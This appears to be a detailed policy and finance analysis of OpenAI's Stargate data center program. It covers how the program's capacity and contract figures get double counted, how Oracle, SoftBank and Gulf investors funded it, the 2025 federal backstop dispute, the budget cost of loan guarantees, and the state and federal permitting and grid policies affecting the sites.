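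Money is *financed* when a lender or investor has committed the cash. A contract alone doesn't do this, because OpenAI can promise to pay Oracle for years of computing without having the money today, and Oracle still has to find the money for the chips. The lenders who turned OpenAI down in 2025 were refusing to finance a planned project.

Money is *spent* once it has been paid to builders and suppliers. The nearest public figure is Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for Abilene, which comes from a model of typical costs rather than financial accounts. It understates spending on the whole program. Epoch AI adds a building's cost when the building starts operating, so its July page for Shackelford lists a current cost of zero, even though contractors had been putting up steel there for months.

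Epoch AI's projections also allow a rough check on the $500 billion. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to cost $53.0 billion and Milam $32.5 billion. Adding Abilene brings the total to $116.7 billion for 4.4 gigawatts of total power, or about $26.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all seven sites would supply nearly the full 10 gigawatts for roughly $250 billion, half the advertised amount.

Part of the gap may come from how power is measured. If the companies meant 10 gigawatts for the computers alone, the same three sites imply a cost of about $380 billion, which still leaves $120 billion unexplained. Expected price increases and replacement chips may account for some of that. The companies' dollar figure also likely includes some of what OpenAI will pay to *use* the data centers, on top of or instead of what they cost to build. Altman seems to have counted this way. *OpenAI's data center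 ambitions collide with reality* (Axios, 2025) quotes a July 2025 memo in which he told staff that the Oracle deal would probably take OpenAI past the $500 billion commitment.

### How one contract becomes two investments

The Oracle contract shows how easily the same capacity can be counted more than once. A developer such as Vantage puts up the building, Oracle fills it with chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. Catz explained on the June 2025 call that Oracle's building partners charge it rent when they finish construction, and that Oracle's own capital spending goes mostly on equipment. OpenAI's payments therefore have to cover the rent, the chips, the electricity, the staff, the interest on any loans and whatever profit Oracle makes.

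Suppose that Oracle supplies the full 4.5 gigawatts, that this figure refers to power for the computers, and that Epoch AI's typical costs apply: $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The same capacity then appears in four sets of accounts.

| Whose accounts | What they record | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Land, buildings and electrical equipment | $63 billion |
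| Oracle | Purchases of computing hardware | $135 billion |
| Chip and server makers | Sales of that hardware to Oracle | $135 billion |
| OpenAI | Payments to Oracle over five years | Over $300 billion |

Building the capacity costs $198 billion, the sum of the first two rows. Someone who added OpenAI's payments would get $498 billion and could report that a single contract had fulfilled the Stargate pledge. Adding the hardware makers' sales as well would bring the total to $633 billion, more than three times the real investment. OpenAI's payments exceed the construction cost by roughly $100 billion. That is also real spending, but it mostly covers Oracle's margin and the cost of running and financing the data centers, and it adds no capacity.

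Cost figures for individual sites can also count different things. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* describes Vantage's Shackelford campus as a $25 billion development, while Epoch AI projects $53.0 billion. The two figures are probably compatible, because a developer's price normally excludes the tenant's computers and Epoch AI's figure includes them. In June 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported a similar kind of figure for the Michigan site. The $16 billion is far too low for 1.4 gigawatts with chips included, but about right for the buildings and electrical equipment.

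Investments in the companies can also cause double counting. *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026. If SB Energy spends that money at Milam, the site's cost already includes it.

The cost of building and the value of a contract should never be added together. The cost of building measures new capacity, so it is the right figure for comparing Stargate with a scenario's assumptions about investment. The value of a contract is better for working out who will be in financial trouble if demand for AI is lower than expected.

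### What belongs on the list

The safest method is to keep separate lists of sites and contracts, with "Stargate" as an optional label on entries in either. The site list records each site's developer, chip owner, user, capacity (and how it is measured), stage and the date of the information. The contract list records each contract's parties, value, length and the sites it pays for. When a tenant changes, as it did next to Abilene, an editor changes one cell and the industry total stays correct.

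Capacity from other cloud companies is the most common source of confusion. The September 2025 total of nearly 7 gigawatts included "ongoing projects with CoreWeave", a company that rents out AI computing, but the release didn't identify them. OpenAI also has deals with Amazon and Google's cloud businesses and with the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras. All of these could count as Stargate if the name is an "umbrella" for OpenAI's computing strategy. They are better recorded as OpenAI contracts outside Stargate unless the companies attach the name to a particular site, because Amazon and Google build for many customers and their construction already appears in the totals for big technology companies' spending. Denton should go on the site list by the same rule, since OpenAI called it Stargate in 2025, but the entry should note that Epoch AI's survey leaves it out.

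OpenAI also has a large American project under a different name. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* announced that the company was designing and developing Project Camellia, a data center in Georgia with 3.2 gigawatts of power arriving between 2028 and 2032. It should be counted separately. The project also suggests that OpenAI's retreat from developing data centers itself, which the Financial Times had described a few months earlier, was only partial.

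Stargate projects abroad fall outside the January 2025 pledge, which covered only the United States. Introl, a data center contractor, lists a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025 with the Emirati AI company G42, and later projects in Norway and Argentina. The Stargate name has not reliably indicated whether OpenAI would go ahead with a project. By spring 2026 it had put a British project on hold, blaming regulation and energy costs, though a British minister told the Financial Times that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed. In Norway, Microsoft took over the lease at Narvik, and OpenAI planned to rent computing there from Microsoft. A tally should list each foreign project under its host country, and the five tests should be applied to that country's government.

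The campus in Pike County, Ohio (PORTS-Pike for short), matters most because of its size and because the federal government is more deeply involved there. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the lease in August. There is a case for including the campus, since two of Stargate's original partners are behind it and Milam has the same landlord and tenant. But the headline does not call it a Stargate site, and at 10 gigawatts it would be larger than all seven sites in Epoch AI's survey combined. Adding it would double Stargate's planned capacity and could make the whole program look like a federal project because of one location. PORTS-Pike should therefore have a separate entry and score. Its 10 gigawatts are also distinct from the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI said it had passed in April, four months before the lease.

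## Tracing who pays and who bears the losses

Abilene is the best site for tracing the money because it was the only Stargate site operating by the fall of 2026. The cash for it passes among OpenAI, Oracle and a developer, each with its own shareholders and lenders. It is easier to establish who pays than who would bear the losses if OpenAI couldn't pay.

### Following the money at Abilene

By May 2025, the developer Crusoe and the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure had raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the eight buildings. JPMorgan provided most of it through construction loans of about $2.3 billion and $7.1 billion. The partners hold the buildings in a joint venture that is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to hold one project and keep its money and debts separate from those of its owners.

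Oracle leases the finished buildings for about 15 years and sells the computing to OpenAI. It owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays, and OpenAI's main contract with Oracle lasts about five years. In its quarterly filing for November 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of future lease payments that weren't yet on its balance sheet. Nearly all of them were for data centers and cloud capacity, on leases of 15 to 19 years.

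Suppose Oracle's annual rent is 10% of the cost of the buildings and electrical equipment. For the full 4.5 gigawatts in the contract, that cost is about $63 billion, so Oracle would pay $6.3 billion a year. After OpenAI's five-year contract ended, Oracle would still owe another $63 billion in rent over the following ten years. OpenAI may well renew, and other customers may want the space, but Oracle carries the risk that neither happens.

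OpenAI pays Oracle out of revenue and new capital. In November 2025, Altman expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by year-end, about a third of the $60 billion a year that the Oracle contract averages. Revenue and investor funding have both grown since. According to The Next Web, the largest contributions to the funding round that closed in March 2026 were $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

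Some of this money returns to the company that supplied it. Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. The arrangement produces real data centers, but it concentrates risk, because a setback at OpenAI would hurt Nvidia both as a shareholder and as a supplier.

The federal government is a small customer of OpenAI. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about 0.3% of the company's average annual payments to Oracle. Federal purchases would have to be more than a hundred times larger to cover half the computing, which is the threshold for the payment test.

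If OpenAI stopped paying, the losses would spread roughly as follows.

| Who | What they have at stake | When they lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shareholders | The value of their shares | First, because creditors have a prior claim |
| Oracle and its shareholders | Chips, and years of rent on the buildings | As soon as payments stop, unless Oracle finds another customer |
| Oracle's bondholders and suppliers | Loans and unpaid bills | If the loss is large enough for Oracle to default |
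| Crusoe and its equity partners | Their share of the $15 billion | If Oracle also stops paying rent and no new tenant pays as much |
| JPMorgan and other construction lenders | The loans on the buildings | After the equity partners have lost their money |

The equity partners' investment gives JPMorgan substantial protection against losses. If Oracle defaulted too and the Abilene buildings sold for 30% less than the $15 billion they cost, the loss would be $4.5 billion. JPMorgan's two loans cover $9.4 billion of that cost, so if the other $5.6 billion is equity, the partners would absorb the entire loss.

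The size of Oracle's loss would depend on why OpenAI failed. If a rival had taken OpenAI's customers, that rival would need computers and might rent Oracle's. If demand for AI had collapsed, Oracle would struggle to find anyone to rent its aging chips. No federal agency is in the chain, so private companies and their investors would bear the losses at Abilene.

### How Oracle raised its share

Oracle has had to borrow and sell shares because it pays for chips years before OpenAI's payments cover them. It spent $55.7 billion on data centers in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after such investment, was minus $23.7 billion, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026, *甲骨文，大涨10%*). Management expected to spend another $90 to $95 billion the following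 year.

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and another $25 billion in February 2026. In June 2026 it set out to raise $40 billion more. By its investor day on 28 October, it had completed a $20 billion share sale. At the event, it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, split equally between debt and equity. The cap doesn't cover the refinancing of existing debt.

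Oracle raised that last $20 billion within days. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), it sold about 86 million shares at $116 each, as well as bonds maturing between 2029 and 2046 with interest rates from 7% to 8.65%. Including the earlier sales, Oracle raised $83 billion in 14 months.

On 20 November, a minute after the US stock market closed, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that the company also dismissed in advance any media report to the contrary, without identifying one. Oracle wrote that its financing, including credit from suppliers, was "in place" and that any further talks with them were about "additional options".

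"Fully funded" means that Oracle expects to have enough money to build what it promised, but OpenAI still has to find the money to pay for it. Oracle is also relying on more than the cash it has. It plans to spend at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027 and had planned to raise $40 billion from investors that year, so most of the rest has to come from its existing business, its customers and its suppliers.

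Oracle expects three arrangements to reduce what it pays upfront, and each exposes its suppliers or customers to a possible loss. A supplier that lets Oracle pay later loses money if Oracle defaults. Customers who bring their own chips bear the loss if the chips become obsolete. Customers who pay in advance could lose their deposits if Oracle never delivers. The Information's *Oracle Keeps a Lid on Capex as Customers Pay Up-Front* reported in September that prepayment was already holding down Oracle's spending.

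Oracle predicts that its free cash flow will turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. That forecast depends heavily on OpenAI. 财联社 reported that Oracle's backlog of signed but undelivered business stood at $664 billion in September 2026. If most of the $300 billion OpenAI contract was still undelivered, it made up roughly 45% of that backlog.

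Investors were worried before the October meeting. Oracle's shares had fallen about 60% in a year, though they rose almost 11% on the day it announced the limit on new funding. Developers' backers had also become more selective. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Blue Owl, which had helped finance Abilene, would not fund the Michigan site, after lenders pressed for stricter terms. The developer found other backers, and construction went ahead.

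In January 2025, S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* suggested that Stargate could be seen as a privately funded equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. By then, the government had announced $32.5 billion in grants and up to $5.5 billion in loans to 32 companies under that law. Oracle's account of its funding for OpenAI includes no such grants or loans.

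### SoftBank's borrowed stake

SoftBank has contributed mainly by buying shares in OpenAI, which can use the money to pay its bills. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), a notice to shareholders, describes an agreement to invest $30 billion in three equal payments in April, July and October 2026. That would bring SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company.

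SoftBank raised the money by selling assets and borrowing. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to invest some of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) records that it drew $30 billion of this and decided to repay the $25.9 billion still outstanding on 15 September.

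SoftBank was still borrowing when it made the repayment. It raised a record $56.5 billion that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. This included $10 billion of dollar bonds, 1 trillion yen of yen bonds and $5 billion more borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. It also included a two-year loan of $11.87 billion, to which around 20 banks committed, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

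SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) reports that SoftBank and its subsidiaries owed 24.7 trillion yen (about $154 billion) on 31 March 2026, excluding leases and bank deposits, up 37% in a year. That total includes the debt of its Japanese telephone business, so OpenAI doesn't account for all of it. SoftBank's stated policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its investments in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. SoftBank calculates this ratio on a different basis from the total above, but the ratio would rise if OpenAI's value fell.

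Lenders found OpenAI's shares hard to accept as security. In April 2026 SoftBank asked banks for a $10 billion margin loan secured on its OpenAI shares, but the banks couldn't agree on what shares in an unlisted company were worth, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank reduced the request to $6 billion in May and returned to $10 billion in July. By then it was offering its own corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). The guarantee would let the banks demand repayment from SoftBank itself.

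SoftBank eventually borrowed $10 billion. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, explains that the formal collateral is the borrower's cash account rather than the OpenAI shares, but the lenders can require more cash or early repayment if the shares fall significantly in value. OpenAI is also SoftBank's tenant in Texas and Ohio, so if OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank could lose rent and have to find extra cash for its lenders at the same time.

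SoftBank took a $3.7 billion loss on advance payments for equipment after changing its plans for American data centers, including the Pike County campus. 凤凰网 reports that it may recover up to $2.1 billion through future purchases. The charge contributed to a quarterly loss of about $7 billion, which Kageyama (2026) compares with a profit of 2.5 trillion yen a year earlier in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*. SoftBank recorded the equipment loss in its own accounts, which is better evidence of who bears construction risk than any announcement.

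SoftBank's stake in OpenAI still looked profitable on paper, since the company valued the $54.6 billion it had invested by the end of September at $99.6 billion. In May, The Next Web (2026) had reported that sellers of OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers by about five to one in some private markets, and that the rating agency S&P had lowered its outlook for SoftBank's credit. By November, investors were discussing a round that would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. But SoftBank can't easily turn its stake into cash, and it owes interest whatever the shares are worth.

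### MGX and other Gulf state money

MGX's money is largely public, unlike SoftBank's and Oracle's. Abu Dhabi launched the fund in March 2024 with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. A small part of MGX may ultimately be private because G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, but the state clearly controls the fund.

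It is much less clear how much MGX has paid toward Stargate. News reports in January 2025 put its planned contribution in the single-digit billions of dollars. But that money was meant for the joint company, and there is no good public evidence that MGX paid anything into it.

Emirati money has reached the program in other ways. MGX bought shares in OpenAI in the October 2024 funding round, before Stargate was announced. Mubadala's asset management arm co-led a $1.38 billion investment in Crusoe, Abilene's developer, in October 2025. Neither investment was for a particular building, and both companies have many other projects, so it isn't possible to say how much of either went to Abilene. Even if all $1.38 billion had come from Mubadala and gone to Abilene, it would have covered less than 5% of the site's estimated cost.

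All of MGX's money counts as Emirati, because Abu Dhabi supplies it, earns any profit and takes any loss. An American recession or change of president would affect MGX's prospects, but Congress couldn't order the fund to keep investing.

The best argument for giving Washington some credit is that it controls access to chips the Emirates want. In May 2025, the two governments announced an agreement on access to advanced American chips, and the White House said the Emirates had committed to invest in US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in their own country. If Washington made chip exports conditional on funding a specific American site, it would be using its authority to direct investment. That would be evidence for the command test, but the money would still be Abu Dhabi's. A general promise to invest in American data centers doesn't show that Washington sent money to Stargate.

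SoftBank's funds also contain Gulf state money, but the fund that invested in OpenAI probably does not. In 2017, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund committed $45 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a $100 billion technology fund, and Mubadala committed $15 billion. SoftBank made its OpenAI investments through Vision Fund 2, which it financed mainly with its own money after failing to attract the same outside backers. SoftBank's March 2026 balance sheet shows 3.75 trillion yen (about $23 billion) of outside investors' interests in its Vision Funds, but that figure does not measure Gulf money in OpenAI.

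SoftBank is a private company, and the Japanese government isn't backing its OpenAI investment either. Japan's state funding for power in Pike County is separate.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

A backstop is a third party's promise to cover the loss if a borrower or tenant fails to pay. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that the company was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. When the interviewer asked what the government's role would be, she replied, "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and agreed that she meant a federal backstop.

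Friar explained that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against the same equipment. The larger loan could matter as much as the lower borrowing cost. If lenders normally advance 70% of the price, a buyer of $10 billion in chips has to find $3 billion elsewhere. If a guarantee persuades them to advance 90%, the buyer has to find only $1 billion.

That evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that both industry and government had to play their part in building American industrial capacity. Her correction is hard to reconcile with the detail of her original answer. Still, she had only described a guarantee that would be useful, and nothing she said showed that OpenAI had applied for one.

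David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major companies developing frontier models, so others would replace any that failed. He added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout, but that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

Altman then posted a longer correction, writing that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. If OpenAI failed, he wrote, other companies would carry on. He did accept two kinds of public money. Governments could build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits. He also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied for any.

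In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, OpenAI had asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain, and for a wider tax credit that would cover data centers. Altman's denial was compatible with the letter, but narrower than the headlines alone might have suggested. OpenAI did want public credit for companies that supply data centers, which would indirectly reduce its own costs.

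Sacks's refusal was narrow too. Read literally, it ruled out a bailout, which rescues a company that is already failing, but not the guarantee Friar had described, which would help a healthy company borrow. A social media post by an adviser also doesn't bind Congress or a later administration.

A year later, the funding Oracle listed for the OpenAI contract came from shareholders, bondholders, suppliers and customers, with no federal guarantee. In 2026, officials reportedly discussed taking equity in AI companies, but buying shares would not commit the government to repaying the companies' lenders. The federal loans that have helped utilities supply data centers don't cover OpenAI's debts either. Private companies can also provide backstops, as Nvidia has in connection with the Ohio campus.

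### What a federal guarantee would cost

The US government budgets for loan guarantees, like loans, at their expected lifetime cost. The agency issuing a guarantee converts that cost into today's money using Treasury interest rates, and Congress normally has to provide the amount before the agency can sign the guarantee.

Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data center, due in five years. The agency expects a 20% chance of default at the end of the third year, after which it could recover half the principal by selling the chips and buildings. The borrower pays a 2% fee upfront, and the Treasury rate is 4%. Leaving aside missed interest, the calculation is:

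expected loss = 20% × ($10 billion − $5 billion) = $1 billion

value today = $1 billion ÷ 1.04³ = $889 million

budget cost = $889 million − $200 million fee = $689 million

The government would record a cost of $689 million while taking responsibility for $10 billion. If the borrower defaulted, the government would pay the lenders $10 billion and eventually recover $5 billion. The law gives agencies standing authority to cover such shortfalls, so Congress wouldn't have to vote again. If the fee were $889 million instead, the budget cost would be zero, even though the government would still have accepted a large risk. The test of who bears the loss therefore has to be separate from the test of who pays.

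The benefit to the borrower could be much larger than the budget cost. If private lenders would charge 7.5% without the guarantee and 4% with it, the borrower saves $350 million a year. Over five years that is worth about $1.56 billion in today's money, or $1.36 billion after the fee, nearly twice the budget cost. Private investors want extra compensation for losses that come when the whole economy is doing badly, and the Treasury rate leaves most of that out. The Congressional Budget Office often publishes a "fair value" estimate that includes it. The $1.36 billion figure is the better one for testing who confers a benefit.

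The estimate depends on the predicted default rate, and agencies have little history with AI data centers to base it on. If the true chance of default were 40%, the budget cost in the example would rise to about $1.58 billion. The recovery rate is equally uncertain, since a tenant is most likely to default when other companies don't want the computers either.

### Whether OpenAI has a guarantee already

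Some people argue that a formal guarantee is unnecessary, because the government would never let companies this large and strategically important collapse. Altman seemed to support this view in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published the same week as Friar's remarks. He said that when something gets big enough, the federal government ends up as the "insurer of last resort". He later said he had meant disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that the government shouldn't insure AI companies.

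The best precedent is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. The companies' securities were explicitly labeled as not guaranteed by the government. Investors assumed the government would step in anyway, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that this belief reduced the companies' borrowing costs by about 0.4 percentage points. The government did step in, taking control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury put about $190 billion into them. A written denial like Altman's or Sacks's therefore can't rule out a rescue.

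But Fannie and Freddie supported much of the country's mortgage lending, and their failure would have stopped it almost immediately. OpenAI's customers could move to another AI company, as Sacks pointed out, and its data centers would still be available to a new tenant. The telecom bust is arguably a closer comparison. WorldCom, which had borrowed heavily and carried much of the internet's traffic, went bankrupt in 2002 without a federal rescue. It kept its network running and emerged from bankruptcy under a new name.

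The interest rates that lenders charge also count against a strong implicit guarantee. Oracle paid between 4.45% and 6.1% on the bonds it sold in September 2025, and between 7% and 8.65% in November 2026. General interest rates may explain some of the rise, but lenders who expected the Treasury to repay them would hardly demand 8.65%. SoftBank paid 8.5% on a ten-year dollar bond in 2026, its highest rate on that type of debt, according to The Edge Singapore. For the loan tied to its OpenAI shares, banks discussed charging 4.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. SoftBank had paid 1.5 points above it in 2018 when it borrowed against its Alibaba shares, which lenders could have sold quickly on the stock market.

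Investors can charge high rates and still think a rescue is possible. If lenders expected to lose 4% a year without any help, and thought there was a one-in-four chance that the government would cover everything, they would need only 3% to break even. An observer would see the 3% but couldn't tell that it would otherwise have been 4%. Investors considered a rescue of Fannie and Freddie almost certain, but the high rates make it unlikely that they are as confident here.

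It also matters whom the government would rescue. If a collapse in AI spending threatened large banks, the government might protect the banks and let shareholders in OpenAI and Oracle lose everything. Lenders to a site like Abilene could then benefit from a policy that did nothing for the AI companies and had little to do with wanting to build more AI.

Investors' reaction to a sudden change in official policy would be better evidence than the level of interest rates. If they had been relying on a rescue, Sacks's post should have made Oracle's debt look riskier. The cost of insuring that debt against default did rise in the following weeks, but Oracle was also taking on large new commitments and investors were growing more nervous about AI spending in general, so the rise can't be attributed to the post.

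## Valuing permits, energy policy, tax breaks and public credit

The federal government does not guarantee Stargate's debts, but a government can lower a project's costs without lending to it. It can speed up permits, lease out land, finance power lines or collect less tax. Judged against market terms, as the benefit test requires, the most publicized federal measures have been worth little to the seven Stargate sites. States and counties have probably given more.

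### Emergency powers and federal land

The day before he announced Stargate, Trump declared a national energy emergency in *Executive Order 14156* (2025). He told federal agencies to use their lawful emergency powers to speed up energy production, mainly from oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower. The order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar. A data center would most plausibly benefit from a quicker federal permit for a gas pipeline, but there is no well-known case of this happening for a Stargate site. Any pipeline or power plant developer can ask for the same treatment.

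Trump also said at the Stargate announcement that he would keep Biden's order on leasing federal sites to data centers, but he revoked it six months later. Its replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), still offers federal land but drops the requirement that developers bring clean power. The White House attributed the revocation to the Biden order's diversity and climate conditions in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

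A project qualifies for help under the July 2025 order if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Cabinet secretaries can also designate projects. At least six of the seven Stargate sites easily exceed the power threshold, but so does almost any large AI campus. The Commerce Department was to launch a program of financial support that "could include" loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The order provides no money for this and depends on appropriations from Congress.

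The order's clause on environmental reviews could matter more if federal money ever arrives. Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of a project they control, but the order has them presume they lack that control if federal aid covers less than half of the project's cost. A $10 billion data center could therefore receive $4.9 billion and probably avoid the review. A tally of federal support should still count that aid, since $4.9 billion would be a very large payment.

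The land program has moved slowly. In April 2025, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) listed possible data center sites. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of that year and operation by the end of 2027 (*Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*, 2025). The list included Pike County, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, but none of the seven Stargate sites, which stand on land that private developers assembled.

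Stargate's partners have no special claim on the federal sites either. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the plan for another former uranium plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus there and the power company NextEra to supply its electricity. The companies are to invest more than $100 billion of private money and expect to finish in 2031, four years after the program's original target.

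The value of federal land to a developer is the difference between the rent it pays and what a similar private site would cost. This saving is usually tiny compared with the cost of a campus. The Shackelford campus covers about 1,200 acres, so at $10,000 an acre, free land would have saved its developer $12 million, or about 0.02% of the campus's projected cost of $53.0 billion. A former uranium plant may be worth far more than bare land of the same size because it already has transmission lines and water, but market rent would include the value of those too.

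### Who could stop a Stargate site

State and local officials have had much more power over the seven sites than federal officials have. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board voted in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for the data center. The developer sued, and construction could go ahead only after the board settled.

The Shackelford campus in Texas is a larger example. It will run on gas engines on the site instead of the state's grid, so it needs an air pollution permit. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues these permits under a program that implements federal clean air law. The supplier, VoltaGrid, already had a permit for 210 engines with 709 megawatts of capacity, about a third of the campus's planned 2.0 gigawatts. Vantage was still building all ten data center buildings at once, assuming a second permit would follow.

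Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, nearly upset that assumption. In late 2025 he said he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter" of AI development, but local anger grew as his November 2026 election approached. In June he ordered regulators to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need, and in August he stopped new ones from connecting to the grid until developers completed an audit. On 21 September he told the environmental agency to stop issuing them permits, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*.

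Accounts differ on how complete the pause was. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. The agency insisted that it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). The pause seems to have been real at least for gas plants. Thomas checked the state's database daily and saw no approvals of plants for data centers for almost two months, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026).

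Abbott lost the election, and regulators resumed work on the permits in mid-November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). On 19 November, VoltaGrid received its second permit, which replaces the first and covers 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts (Thomas, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, 2026). Before the pause, the agency had expected to issue it on 15 December, so it came almost four weeks early. The timing was fortunate for the project because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a longer pause after she takes office on 19 January, but has acknowledged that she can't stop data centers that already have their permits.

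OpenAI's rivals went through the same process. Elon Musk's SpaceX received a permit that week for turbines near Brownsville. A developer building for Anthropic south of Dallas had permission for about 490 of the 1,600 megawatts it needed and was waiting for the rest.

Even a short permit delay can be expensive. Suppose that $30 billion of computers, enough for one gigawatt, sit idle for a month because they have no power. Financing them at 8% a year costs $200 million that month. If they last five years, they also lose $500 million in value, which brings the total to about $700 million. Companies can avoid much of this by ordering chips later, so the total is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. A faster permit alone doesn't meet the benefit test, so the figure belongs in a note beside it.

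### Grid connections and the cost of power

Sites that do use the grid face another wait, because the grid operator must study whether its lines and power plants can serve them. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to write national rules for connecting very large users. FERC began writing them but decided a national rule would take too long, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains.

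In June 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules within 60 days. It wanted faster studies, clearer transmission costs, and better terms for data centers that bring their own power plants or can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The Department of Energy (2026) praised the orders as a response to Wright's directive. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) saw the orders as falling short of what the administration had wanted.

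Progress since then has been uneven. In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to cut off large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and looked discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM's would study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

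It is too early to put a dollar value on these reforms, and they would not apply to much of Stargate. FERC's orders don't cover the main Texas grid, and the three Texas sites account for 4.4 of the roughly 9.6 gigawatts planned across all seven sites. The utility around the Doña Ana site isn't a member of any of the six operators. That leaves about 3 gigawatts in Wisconsin, Michigan and northern Ohio. If the reforms brought one of those sites online several months sooner, the idle-computer calculation would give a rough upper limit on the gain. Amazon or Google would gain just as much from the same rules.

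The administration has also asked AI companies to pay more for power. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies promise to build, bring or buy all the electricity their data centers need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also promise to keep paying even if they don't use the power. OpenAI and Oracle signed on 4 March alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and Trump extended the pledge to developers, power providers and state officials in July, according to the EPA.

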